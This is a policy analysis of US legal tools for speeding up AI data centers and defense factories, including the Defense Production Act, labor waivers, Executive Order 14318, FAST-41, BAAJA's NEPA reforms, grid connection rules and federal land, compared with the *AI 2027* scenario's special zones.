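- Title I lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them before other orders. He must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.
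- Title III lets him expand production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies.
- Title VII contains definitions and general powers, such as letting companies cooperate under voluntary agreements.

The original 1950 act also let the president requisition property, set ceilings on prices and wages, and settle labor disputes. Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The power to requisition property is the closest match for what the president does in *AI 2027*. Without it, the story depends on the companies' leaders choosing not to sue.

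Title I of the Defense Production Act would be most useful for scarce equipment. Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives gas turbines as an example in ChinaTalk's *Energy*. The president could declare AI a national security priority and have manufacturers fill data-center orders first. This wouldn't increase the supply of equipment, so some other buyers would wait longer.

That buyer could be a defense factory. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) cites figures for the region served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C. The region has 55% of US titanium capacity, half of aluminum capacity and 31% of steel capacity. Companies plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers there, equal to about 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. In a war, arms makers would need much more of the same electricity. Anyone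 who argues for giving power to data centers on national security grounds therefore has to show that AI is worth more to the military than the steel and titanium.

Title III of the Defense Production Act provides money, which can't remove regulatory delays. In April 2026 the president formally found that financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers were holding up energy projects essential to national defense, but New York's data-center moratorium followed less than three months later. Most of the money has also gone elsewhere. In October the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

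DPA funding could grow, as the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year. Even that is less than 5% of what the biggest technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026, so the act matters to AI companies mainly as a source of legal power.

### Whether the act can speed up permits

Policy writers disagree about permits. Tim Fist, Datta's colleague, recommends using the DPA to speed up approvals for data centers on federal land, where NEPA applies automatically. Datta insists that the goal is to simplify the procedures for environmental review, not to escape environmental rules. He thinks security exemptions would be most useful for reducing the risk of lawsuits. Yet the DPA's three titles, as the Congressional Research Service summarizes them, include no general power over federal permits.

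The Trump administration made a much bolder claim about state permits in a dispute over an oil pipeline near Santa Barbara, California, that had been closed since a 2015 spill. Under a 2020 court settlement, the pipeline could reopen only if the state fire marshal approved. The new owner, Sable Offshore, wanted to restart it, but the state resisted.

On 3 March 2026 the Justice Department's legal office concluded that a DPA order can override state law. The opinion, the Department of Justice's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), reasons that a valid presidential order has the force of federal law, and federal law prevails over state law under the Constitution. The law firm summary Beveridge & Diamond's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* sets out the other steps:

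1. Title I lets the president give priority to certain contracts, allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense, and do both to maximize domestic energy supplies.
2. These words are broad enough for an order to produce and transport oil even where state law forbids it.
3. Another section protects anyone who obeys a DPA order from damages and penalties, so the state can't punish the company.
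4. Courts probably can't review the finding that the order is necessary.

Ten days later the Energy Department ordered Sable to restart (Roosevelt Institute, *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, 2026). California sued, arguing that the department was unlawfully using the order to try to displace state law and the court settlement (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Seeks to Halt Trump Administration’s Illegal Greenlight*, 2026).

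*Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) describes two later rulings in which federal judges took different approaches. On 14 July Judge Dolly Gee dismissed a suit by Sable against Santa Barbara County, which had denied it permits. She read the act as giving some contracts priority over others, and found that Sable hadn't identified one that had to give way. She didn't decide whether the act overrides local permits.

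On 19 August Judge Stephen Wilson refused to block the restart, accepting that the act implicitly lets the president override state law. He said the order prevails over "any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to operate the onshore pipeline" (Oil & Gas Journal, *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*). California immediately appealed. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Goldberg that no court had read the act so broadly. James Coleman, who teaches energy law at the University of Minnesota, wouldn't predict the outcome.

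This dispute matters more to the zones than any of the environmental exemptions do, because local zoning is one of the main obstacles to a large site and no other federal power can override it on private land. If Judge Wilson is right, the government could perhaps order a company to produce drones at a particular site and tell the county that its zoning code can't stop the work. The Justice Department's opinion relies on three Title I provisions, only one of which is limited to energy.

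Judge Gee's reading seems closer to the text of the act, which deals with contracts and the allocation of goods. If Congress had meant to let presidents cancel state environmental law, it would probably have said so, as it did for border barriers. Coleman points out that even if the government won, states would keep their power to issue some permits under federal laws such as the Clean Water Act. The same reasoning should apply to most of the air permits a factory needs. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't address federal environmental law, except where the 2020 settlement was based on it.

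The act is also temporary. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of this year's stopgap spending law, moved the act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the stopgap in early September.

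A reform bill would extend the act to 2031 but allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. The restriction would be weaker than it looks because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

### Labor rules

Existing powers to waive labor rules are narrower than those for environmental rules. The Defense Production Act gives the president little power over labor rules. The section that gives defense contracts priority excludes employment contracts, so the president can't use it to make people work in a particular factory. The act also doesn't authorize wage controls unless Congress approves them by joint resolution.

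The president can suspend the Davis-Bacon Act, which sets minimum pay on federal construction projects, "in the event of a national emergency". The statute doesn't define such an emergency, limit how long a suspension can last, or mention court review. The most recent suspension was in September 2005, when President George W. Bush suspended the act in parts of four states hit by Hurricane Katrina. He reversed the suspension two months later under pressure from Congress. President Nixon suspended the act nationwide in 1971 because construction wages were rising too fast.

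Bush's order shows that a president can waive a labor rule in a defined area. A similar waiver would change little in *AI 2027*. Wall Street funds the zones in the race ending, and the Davis-Bacon Act generally doesn't apply to privately funded construction. The workers there also earn far more than the usual local wage.

The national-defense exemption in the Occupational Safety and Health Act could matter more. It lets the Labor Secretary grant exemptions from any part of the act that are "necessary and proper to avoid serious impairment of the national defense". The secretary must first give notice and offer a hearing, and an exemption can last more than six months only if affected employees are notified and offered a hearing. People who object can go to court. Nobody has used this power for anything like an industrial zone. About half the states run their own safety programs, with their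 own standards.

These conditions are a poor fit for the zones in *AI 2027*, where a new machine design might arrive every few weeks. The Labor Secretary would have to explain to the workers whose safety was at stake why following the safety rules would seriously harm the country's defense.

No comparable power exists for the minimum wage, overtime or the right to join a union in the private sector. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, however, the president can ask a court to halt a strike or lockout for 80 days if it would endanger national health or safety. President Bush last did so in 2002, to reopen the West Coast ports. The union keeps its contract rights, and its members can strike once the 80 days are over.

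### The 2025 order on federal unions

Federal employees have weaker bargaining protections than private employees. A 1978 law lets the president exclude an agency from collective bargaining if its primary functions include intelligence, investigation or national security work, and if bargaining there would be inconsistent with national security. On 27 March 2025 President Trump used this law to exclude all or part of many agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs and Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. His order covered roughly a million workers.

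Unions argued that the president was punishing them for opposing him, and that caring for veterans isn't national security work. District judges blocked the order for some unions in April and June 2025. Appeals courts suspended both rulings while the cases continued, and agencies began canceling contracts. In December 2025 the House voted 231–195 to restore bargaining, with 20 Republicans in favor. The bill still had to pass the Senate, and then needed either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

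The order shows how far a president can stretch a security exception when judges hesitate to second-guess him. But the exception applies only where the government is the employer. A welder at a private drone factory has rights under the National Labor Relations Act, which contains no such exception.

### Labor in the Second World War

The United States did not deregulate labor during its largest military buildup. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, union leaders promised not to strike during the war. In January 1942, President Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board to settle disputes, with members from unions, business and the public.

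In return, the board offered unions stable membership. In many war plants, workers who belonged to a union had to remain members until the contract ended. Union membership rose from about 10 million in 1941 to more than 14 million in 1945. Ford had signed its first union contract in June 1941, so the workers who built a bomber an hour at Willow Run belonged to the United Auto Workers. Federal law still required overtime pay after 40 hours.

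In July 1942 the board limited general wage increases to 15% above January 1941 levels, and from October employers needed its approval for most raises. These rules would have prohibited the very high salaries that attract workers to the zones in *AI 2027*.

The no-strike promise didn't always hold. After coal miners walked out in 1943, Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto and passed the War Labor Disputes Act, which let him seize plants threatened by strikes and made it a crime to encourage a strike in a seized plant. The government seized dozens of businesses during the war. There were still nearly 5,000 strikes in 1944, but most were short, and together they took up only about 0.1% of working time.

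Many states suspended their limits on women's working hours and night shifts because war plants ran around the clock. Overall, though, the government restricted strikes and wages but gave unions more security in return, and production rose enormously. This weakens the claim that a military buildup requires waiving labor law. It is weaker evidence on whether waiving those laws would have sped up the buildup, since nobody knows how quickly the same plants would have grown without unions or overtime pay.

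### What a zone would need from Congress

Existing powers, even combined, would not create a zone free of environmental and labor law. The table shows how close a president could get for a private factory on private land.

| Rule | Closest existing power | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| County zoning and state environmental law | DPA order, if the courts accept it | State permits issued under federal law |
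| NEPA | Emergency procedures | Some review, where a federal decision is involved |
| Hazardous air pollutants | Presidential exemption | Limits on other pollutants; a new decision every two years |
| Other air and water permits | 90-day emergency orders, for electricity only | Nearly all requirements for factories |
| Endangered species | Defense secretary's finding | Protection from private actions that involve no federal agency |
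| Review of new chemicals | Presidential national-defense waiver | Nothing under that act |
| Pay on federal construction | Davis-Bacon suspension | The minimum wage and overtime |
| Workplace safety | National-defense exemption | Hearings; state standards |
| Private-sector unions | 80-day halt to a strike | The right to organize and, later, to strike |
| Minimum wage and overtime | None | All requirements |

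A president who used every law in the table could build a zone with fewer environmental obstacles than any other industrial site in the country, but most federal labor law would still apply. The zone's permission to operate would depend on separate findings by several officials, and some of those findings would expire within months.

Congress would have to pass a law to exempt private factories from ordinary pollution permits, suspend wage and union laws, or make the waivers last. It could do all three with one clause modeled on the border law, letting an official waive all legal requirements for defense factories in a designated area. Congress passed the 2005 border clause in a bill that also funded the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so a broad waiver can pass as part of a bill that few members want to oppose. Constitutional limits would still apply, such as the requirement that the government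 pay for land it takes.

A president might also act before the courts can rule. On 13 March 2026 the Energy Department ordered Sable to restart, and the pipeline was already operating when Judge Wilson ruled on California's request to block the order more than five months later. The zones in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* are running three months after the governments announce them. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, suggested in the interview with Fist and Datta that no later administration would switch off a data center because its owner had taken advantage of lax rules.

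Courts can be faster, however. Within about a month, a judge blocked the 2025 order on federal unions from applying to one of them. Investors putting trillions of dollars into factories would therefore have good reason to want an act of Congress before they started.

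## Faster federal permits for data centers since 2025

Since 2025 the federal government has mostly used ordinary procedures to speed up data centers and has reserved its security waivers for other industries. President Trump's main step was Executive Order 14318, signed on 23 July 2025. The order directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law", so it can't suspend the Clean Air Act or any other statute.

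### Which projects qualify

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity for AI work, such as training or running models. The order also covers "components", meaning the power lines, pipelines and other infrastructure that data centers depend on, and factories that mainly make products such as gas turbines, transformers, chips and network switches.

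A data center or component project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Every data center that fits the order's definition passes the 100-megawatt test, so the other tests matter mainly for components. The order gives no criteria for the last two tests, so a $50 million transformer factory could qualify if one of the four secretaries chose it.

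### What the order tells agencies to do

The order provides no money itself, but it requires the Commerce Secretary to launch a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output.

Agencies had ten days to list existing categorical exclusions under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) that could help qualifying projects. The White House Council on Environmental Quality then coordinates new exclusions for actions that normally have no significant environmental effect. An agency may justify a new exclusion on "any sufficient basis" and decides for itself what is sufficient.

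The order also keeps some federal funding from triggering a NEPA review. NEPA already exempts financial help if the agency has little control over how the recipient uses it. The order presumes the agency has little control whenever federal money covers less than half of a project's cost. For example, a $900 million federal loan to a $2 billion campus would cover 45% of the cost, so it wouldn't normally trigger a review. If the campus also needed an Army Corps permit to fill a large wetland, the permit would still trigger one.

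The Army Corps had 180 days to consider a new nationwide wetlands permit, a standing approval that developers can use without applying for an individual permit. The existing permit covered only projects that destroy less than half an acre of wetland, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*. The administration wanted to remove that limit. The 2026 permits explicitly name data centers but still cover only small fills, according to Compute Law Blog.

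The order directs wildlife agencies to assess ten years of common construction work together at sites that the Interior and Energy Departments identify, instead of reviewing each project separately. It also opens some federal land and military bases to data centers.

The order gives its broadest instruction to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), telling it to speed up permits by changing its rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the laws on toxic waste and chemicals. Those changes could affect pollution limits as well as procedures. Beveridge & Diamond point out that many parts of the order have no practical effect until agencies rewrite their regulations, which is slow and invites lawsuits.

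The EPA has acted fastest through guidance. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the agency exempted "islanded" power sources, such as a gas plant that supplies only a data center, from rules on certain pollutants that cause acid rain. Developers who follow the guidance therefore don't need a decision under those rules.

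### FAST-41

Much of the order relies on FAST-41, a program named after Title 41 of a 2015 transportation law. The Permitting Council, which has members from 13 federal agencies, runs the program. Once a project joins, the agencies agree on a timetable for all its federal reviews and permits, and the Council posts the timetable on a public website and manages the project's progress. FAST-41 doesn't change any environmental standard or require an agency to approve anything.

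The Council can also list a project for transparency only, publishing the project's schedule without admitting it to the full program. The order requires the Council's director to list data centers this way first and then move eligible ones into the full program.

The program had 85 active projects in the 2025 fiscal year, 43 of them mines, according to the Permitting Council's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026). It did not add a data center until April 2026, more than eight months after the order. In June the Council added the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio, which is planned to use 10 gigawatts and would be the largest AI data center in the world.

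States can include their own permits in the timetable. Montana joined in October 2026, during a dispute over a proposed data center at Broadview, as KTVQ's *Montana joins federal fast-track permitting program* (2026) reports.

Compute Law Blog's claim that FAST-41 can shorten reviews by roughly 18 months relies on the Permitting Council's list of its own accomplishments. The program included no data centers until 2026, and its managers may select well-prepared projects that would have finished early anyway.

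### The order it replaced

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It also aimed to get large AI data centers built quickly, partly on national-security grounds. But it focused on federal sites, where developers had to pay the full cost of the infrastructure, add enough clean power to match their needs, meet high labor standards and help evaluate the security risks of the models they trained.

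President Trump's order revoked Biden's order and contains none of these conditions. It extends help to private land and to component factories. Its list of favored power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, but not wind or solar.

Biden and Trump drew opposite conclusions about regulation from much the same security concern within about six months, so believing in an AI race doesn't settle which rules to remove. Biden used the government's bargaining power as a landlord to add requirements, while Trump dropped them.

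### How the government justifies the changes

The order describes AI data centers and other advanced industries as "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership". It does not mention China or jobs. It also promises to "vault the United States further into the lead", whereas the argument in *AI 2027* rests on each government's fear of falling behind.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on the same day, is more explicit. Its full title begins *Winning the Race*, and it contrasts China's rapid expansion of its power grid with decades of American stagnation. It also presents the buildout as a source of work for electricians and other skilled trades. In a passage that Beveridge & Diamond quote, it claims that permitting and other regulations "make it almost impossible to build this infrastructure" at the speed required. That is an exaggeration,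 since OpenAI's Texas site got its first turbine permit within two weeks of applying, and the US already has about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters.

The White House's *Achieving Energy Dominance to Power American Prosperity*, a chapter of an economic report, treats dependence on Chinese solar panels and grid batteries as a security threat. That is a reason to make the equipment at home, but it isn't evidence that permits are slowing America down.

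The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) justifies the council's help for the Ohio campus partly by citing national defense and the "global AI technology race". By late 2026, economic arguments were at least as prominent. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) leads with faster permits, lower costs and more jobs. At the signing, Trump also presented the act as a way to compete with China, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026).

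These faster procedures would be lawful even if there were no race against a dangerous rival. A project can join FAST-41 without any finding about national security, whereas a presidential exemption from hazardous air pollution limits requires one.

### NEPA in court and in Congress

The largest changes to NEPA came from outside the order. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations for NEPA reviews, so each agency now writes its own rules.

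In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. A lower court had thrown out the railway's approval, partly because the agency hadn't fully studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling. It held that an agency needn't study projects separate in time or place from the one under review, and that judges should give agencies substantial deference.

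An agency reviewing a data center's wetland permit can therefore more easily leave out a separate power plant that will supply the center from miles away. A gas plant on the same campus is harder to leave out because it may be part of the same project.

Congress considered several bills. The SPEED Act, which would have reduced the number of federal actions that require NEPA review, passed the House 221–196 in December 2025, CIO Dive reports. The House Judiciary Committee's Protect American AI Act (2026) would have limited lawsuits over federal permits for data centers. The committee delayed its vote on the bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026).

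A broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), passed the Senate 62–33 and the House 249–176, and Trump signed it on 3 December 2026. It applies to infrastructure generally, but *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) calls it "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure.

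The main changes to NEPA lawsuits, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), are:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue, where they previously had up to six years.
- They can sue only if they raised the issue during the public comment period and allege direct harm.
- A judge can't halt work temporarily on the basis of a possible NEPA violation alone.
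- A judge who finds a review inadequate can only send it back to the agency for correction, and the project may continue in the meantime.

The shorter, 150-day deadline for lawsuits attracted the most attention, though it may be the least important change. David Bookbinder, a critic of the bill, thinks 150 days is more than enough for anyone who followed the review, and that plaintiffs try to sue quickly anyway. His main objection to the NEPA changes, in Bookbinder (2026), *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, is that they make what remains of NEPA unenforceable.

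The limit on what judges can order is close to a waiver of NEPA, though not of the pollution limits in other laws. Previously, if an agency had ignored a data center's effect on a river, a judge could cancel the permit and stop construction until the agency had studied it. Now the developer can keep building while the agency corrects its work, and may finish before the study is done. The agency must still do the study, but its failure to do so no longer has much consequence for the developer.

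BAAJA also reduces how many projects need a detailed study. An agency may combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project, or accept an equivalent state review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). The new exclusions include certain gas pipeline activities, geothermal tests, and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million (Johansson, *BAAJA and NEPA*, 2026). These would help supply a data center, but none of these examples covers building one.

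The act also protects permits that agencies have already issued. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, explains that renewable-energy groups and Democrats wanted this protection because the Trump administration had been obstructing renewable projects. Bookbinder, an opponent of the bill, read its October version as also making federal environmental law almost impossible to enforce against any project with a federal permit. No court has tested that interpretation, but if courts accept it, BAAJA would do much more than speed up permitting.

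### How much time a lawsuit costs

Joule Post cites two studies of the delays that BAAJA is meant to prevent. Resources for the Future, a research institute, looked at solar and wind projects that had completed full environmental impact statements. Those that opponents challenged in court took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the rest. The Breakthrough Institute reviewed 387 NEPA appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years.

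These figures probably overstate what the act will save. Opponents tend to sue over the most damaging or unpopular projects, which might have taken longer even without a lawsuit. Some of the challenges also succeeded, and those delays let agencies correct mistakes. A data center on private land usually has no impact statement to sue over, so most of the benefit will come indirectly, from power lines and pipelines that are built sooner.

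Estimates of review times also vary. The White House uses an average of 4.5 years for permitting one energy project, while a NEPA review took a little over two years in 2024, according to its economic report. The figures measure different things, but a two-year review leaves much less time to save. Nobody has yet measured the effect of BAAJA, which is days old and gives agencies until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

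### Connecting to the grid

New grid connections commonly take four to seven years in areas with little spare capacity, and some utilities quote up to ten, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research reported in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026).

In October 2025 the Energy Secretary told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid. In June 2026 FERC responded by ordering the six regional grid operators it regulates to show that their rules for data centers and factories were adequate, or propose better ones. FERC justified the orders by citing the needs of "the innovation economy and national security".

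FERC's show-cause orders did less than the administration wanted. They didn't by themselves change any grid operator's rules (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*), and FERC took no action in the parts of the country without a regional operator (Bracewell, 2026).

State authority has also limited what FERC can approve. PJM, the largest of these operators, wanted to cut power at times to large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

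A one-year study would be much quicker than the present process, but the utility would then have to build any lines and substations found to be needed. BAAJA gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines and aims to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The payment provision restores, as law, something close to one of the conditions in Biden's order.

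### AI-drafted environmental reviews

The AI Action Plan also recommends using AI to speed up environmental reviews. It names PermitAI, an Energy Department project in which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is building tools to search past NEPA documents, sort public comments and help officials draft new text. BAAJA supports this work by requiring agencies to follow common data and technology standards.

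In early 2026 the laboratory and OpenAI tested AI agents on sections of NEPA documents and estimated that the agents could cut drafting time by up to 15%. If drafting takes 12 months of a two-year review, that saves less than two months. AI models have improved a lot since then, so the saving may now be larger. However, AI can't shorten a public comment period or a seasonal bird survey. OpenAI needs permits for its own data centers, so the estimate would be more credible if independent tests confirmed it.

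PermitAI is a very modest step toward the AI drug regulators in *AI 2027*, and human officials are still responsible for the result. Mistakes could become more serious after BAAJA. If an AI tool invents a study or misses a protected species, a judge can order the agency to correct the review but can no longer stop the project over the error.

### One data center in Virginia

The first data center to join FAST-41 was the QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5, in Henrico County, Virginia. Four buildings on the campus were already running. QTS wants federal permits for two more and expects to start construction by January 2028, according to the Permitting Council (2026). That is 21 months after the project joined FAST-41, though the date may depend on the company's plans as much as on permits.

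The Army Corps of Engineers leads the federal review, which suggests that the new buildings would affect wetlands or streams. The table shows how the recent changes apply. The Permitting Council hasn't announced that QTS may skip any step.

| Step | Who decides | Effect of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule of federal decisions | Permitting Council and agencies | Added by FAST-41 |
| Federal permit and NEPA review | Army Corps | Still required, with a fixed timetable and probably a narrower study |
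| Endangered species consultation, if needed | Federal wildlife agencies | Shortened by BAAJA |
| Lawsuits over the NEPA review | Federal appeals court | Shorter deadline; construction can continue |
| Water quality certification, if needed | Virginia | Stays with the state, but BAAJA makes refusal harder |
| Air permit for backup generators | Virginia | Stays with the state |
| Zoning and building permits | Henrico County | Stays with the county |
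| Grid connection | Utility, under state and federal rules | No change yet |

QTS's chief operations officer, Ryan Hunter, called data infrastructure vital to "America's competitiveness and national security" and promised that the campus would "meet or exceed" all federal and state environmental requirements. The company uses the security argument to ask for a predictable schedule but hasn't asked for relief from the rules.

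For most data centers, state and local decisions matter more than federal ones. Liu and colleagues report that the vast majority are on private land. In the first half of 2026, at least 106 data centers, with about $198 billion in planned investment, were blocked or delayed amid local opposition. Executive Order 14318 gives federal officials no power to overrule a county board, and BAAJA leaves zoning to states and counties.

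### How this compares with the scenarios

In *AI 2027*, governments waive red tape in the zones. The word "waive" doesn't appear in Executive Order 14318, and most of the order's provisions speed up procedures but leave the rules in force. Some measures go further. The presumption about federal funding removes some NEPA reviews, the EPA's guidance exempts some gas plants from acid-rain rules, and BAAJA leaves NEPA's duties in place but makes them hard to enforce. All of these concern environmental rules, and none applies only within a zone.

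The order also has a narrower purpose than the zones, which mass-produce robots and weapons. It helps data centers, their power supply and the factories that make their components, and it doesn't mention robots, drones or missiles. A drone factory couldn't qualify even if the defense secretary wanted to designate it, though an AI-run chip factory could. But "components" include any products "required to build" data centers, and the order's list of examples isn't complete. If construction robots became essential for building data centers, a factory that made them could reasonably claim to qualify.

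The two have almost nothing in common on labor. The order contains no general waiver of labor law and doesn't mention wages, working hours, unions or workplace safety. Its only reference to workers is a phrase about the Defense Department's "energy, workforce, and mission needs". Trump removed the extra labor standards for data centers on federal sites when he revoked Biden's order, but ordinary laws on overtime, safety and union membership still apply there.

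## Data centers on federal land and proposals for special zones

The zones in *AI 2027* need land as well as permission to build on it. The federal government owns about 640 million acres, more than a quarter of the country. When it leases land to a developer, the county usually loses its zoning power over that land. But the lease is a federal decision, so it triggers a review under NEPA, the federal environmental-review law.

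### What changes on federal land

Anthropic calls this trade "swapping out" state and local zoning for NEPA review, and thinks developers should welcome it because the government can speed up its own reviews but can do little to speed up a county board's. Anthropic also says that federal land protects a project from other state restrictions, and that a power line crossing only federal land needs no state or local approval. This is broadly right about zoning, but how much other state law still applies depends on the type of federal land.

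On most federal land in the West, state law applies unless it conflicts with federal law. The Supreme Court's main decision on such conflicts is *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), in which California wanted a company mining limestone in a national forest at Big Sur to get a state coastal permit. The Court assumed that federal law overrides state decisions about how federal land may be used, but held 5–4 that the state could impose environmental conditions. So a state probably can't use zoning to keep a data center off this land, but it can limit pollution from its generators.

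A federal enclave is land over which a state has given up its authority, usually when the federal government bought the land for a fort or arsenal. Many military bases are enclaves, at least in part, and neighboring parcels on the same base can have different rules. State laws that were in force at the handover generally continue there as federal law, but later ones don't apply unless Congress extends them. Since 1940 the federal government has had to accept this authority formally, so land it acquires today doesn't become an enclave automatically.

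Enclave status matters most for state labor law. If a state handed over a base in 1938 and passed its first minimum wage law in 1960, a private employer on the base would generally owe only the federal minimum. State protections that predate the transfer can survive, however. In 1940 the Supreme Court applied one such New York safety rule to contractors building a post office in Manhattan. Congress has also extended state workers' compensation laws to all federal land.

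Exemption from state law doesn't always help employers. Florida's right-to-work law forbids contracts that make workers pay union fees. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that the law didn't apply at federal enclaves including Patrick Air Force Base, which left the union there in a stronger position than unions elsewhere in Florida.

| Rule | Private land | Federal land outside an enclave | Federal enclave |
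|---|---|---|---|
| County zoning | Applies | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| NEPA | Applies only if the project needs a federal decision | Applies to the lease | Applies to the lease |
| Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| The state's own environmental laws | Apply | Mostly apply | Older laws only, unless Congress extends newer ones |
| State wage and workplace laws | Apply | Mostly apply | Older laws only, unless Congress extends newer ones |
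| Federal wage, safety and union laws | Apply | Apply | Apply |

Pollution limits and labor law apply on all federal land, and an enclave is the closest thing in existing law to a special economic zone. States also keep some influence over what a site needs from outside. At the Energy Department's site in Paducah, Kentucky, for example, the state's utility regulator must approve the contract to supply power to the planned data centers.

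### Energy Department sites

In April 2025 the Energy Department asked companies for ideas about building data centers on 16 of its sites, and hoped to have some running by the end of 2027. MeriTalk reports that the department had evaluated thousands of acres for rapid construction. In July it picked four of the sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department said it wanted to lower energy costs and "help power the global AI race".

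Progress has been slower than planned. Rorie's *DOE selects four complex sites for AI data center deployment* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Energy could choose developers by the end of that year. The department announced its choices for Paducah and Savannah River in July 2026.

The investment firm Brookfield will develop the data centers at Paducah and NextEra Energy will supply the power, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Private investors are to provide more than $100 billion. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the project would help ensure that the United States "wins the AI race". But construction is due to finish in 2031, so if AI advances roughly as fast as in *AI 2027*, much of the campus will open too late to affect the race.

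At Savannah River, the contractor Amentum is negotiating a lease that would take effect in phases (World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026)). The data center would run on gas at first and on advanced nuclear reactors later. The Department of Energy also invited proposals for Idaho and Oak Ridge. Pounds reported in August 2026 that the department had turned down the Oak Ridge proposals, at least for now, to concentrate on completing its leases for Paducah and for Portsmouth in Ohio (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

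Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant, now has the largest project, though it wasn't one of the four sites named in July 2025. The 10-gigawatt PORTS campus planned there joined the federal FAST-41 permitting program in June 2026. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank, held a groundbreaking ceremony in March. OpenAI has agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts for 20 years, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). The first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, will run mainly on the existing grid. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on more than 9 gigawatts of gas plants to power the rest.

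However, the first data centers may be on private land, where they would gain nothing from the legal status of federal land. The old plant is still being cleaned up after decades of radioactive contamination, and SB Energy has asked Ohio for permission to fill streams and wetlands on a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby. Forster reports that the company already has options to buy this land. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) describes applications from October for six data center buildings and a large gas plant, and says the project is spreading across private land around the site.

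The county is also negotiating over money. Under draft terms from Pike County (2026), each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, the company would pay $120 million by September 2029, plus about $5.4 million a year for each working building. These payments would total $1.5 billion if it completes all 17 buildings, but about $610 million if it stops at six. The terms are dated 18 November and describe construction as "expected to begin in 2026", which left six weeks for it to start.

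| Site | Land | Planned size | Terms | Security reason given | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | Several thousand acres, partly private | 10 GW | SB Energy builds and owns; OpenAI rents for 20 years | National defense and the AI race | Ceremony in March; county terms still in draft in November |
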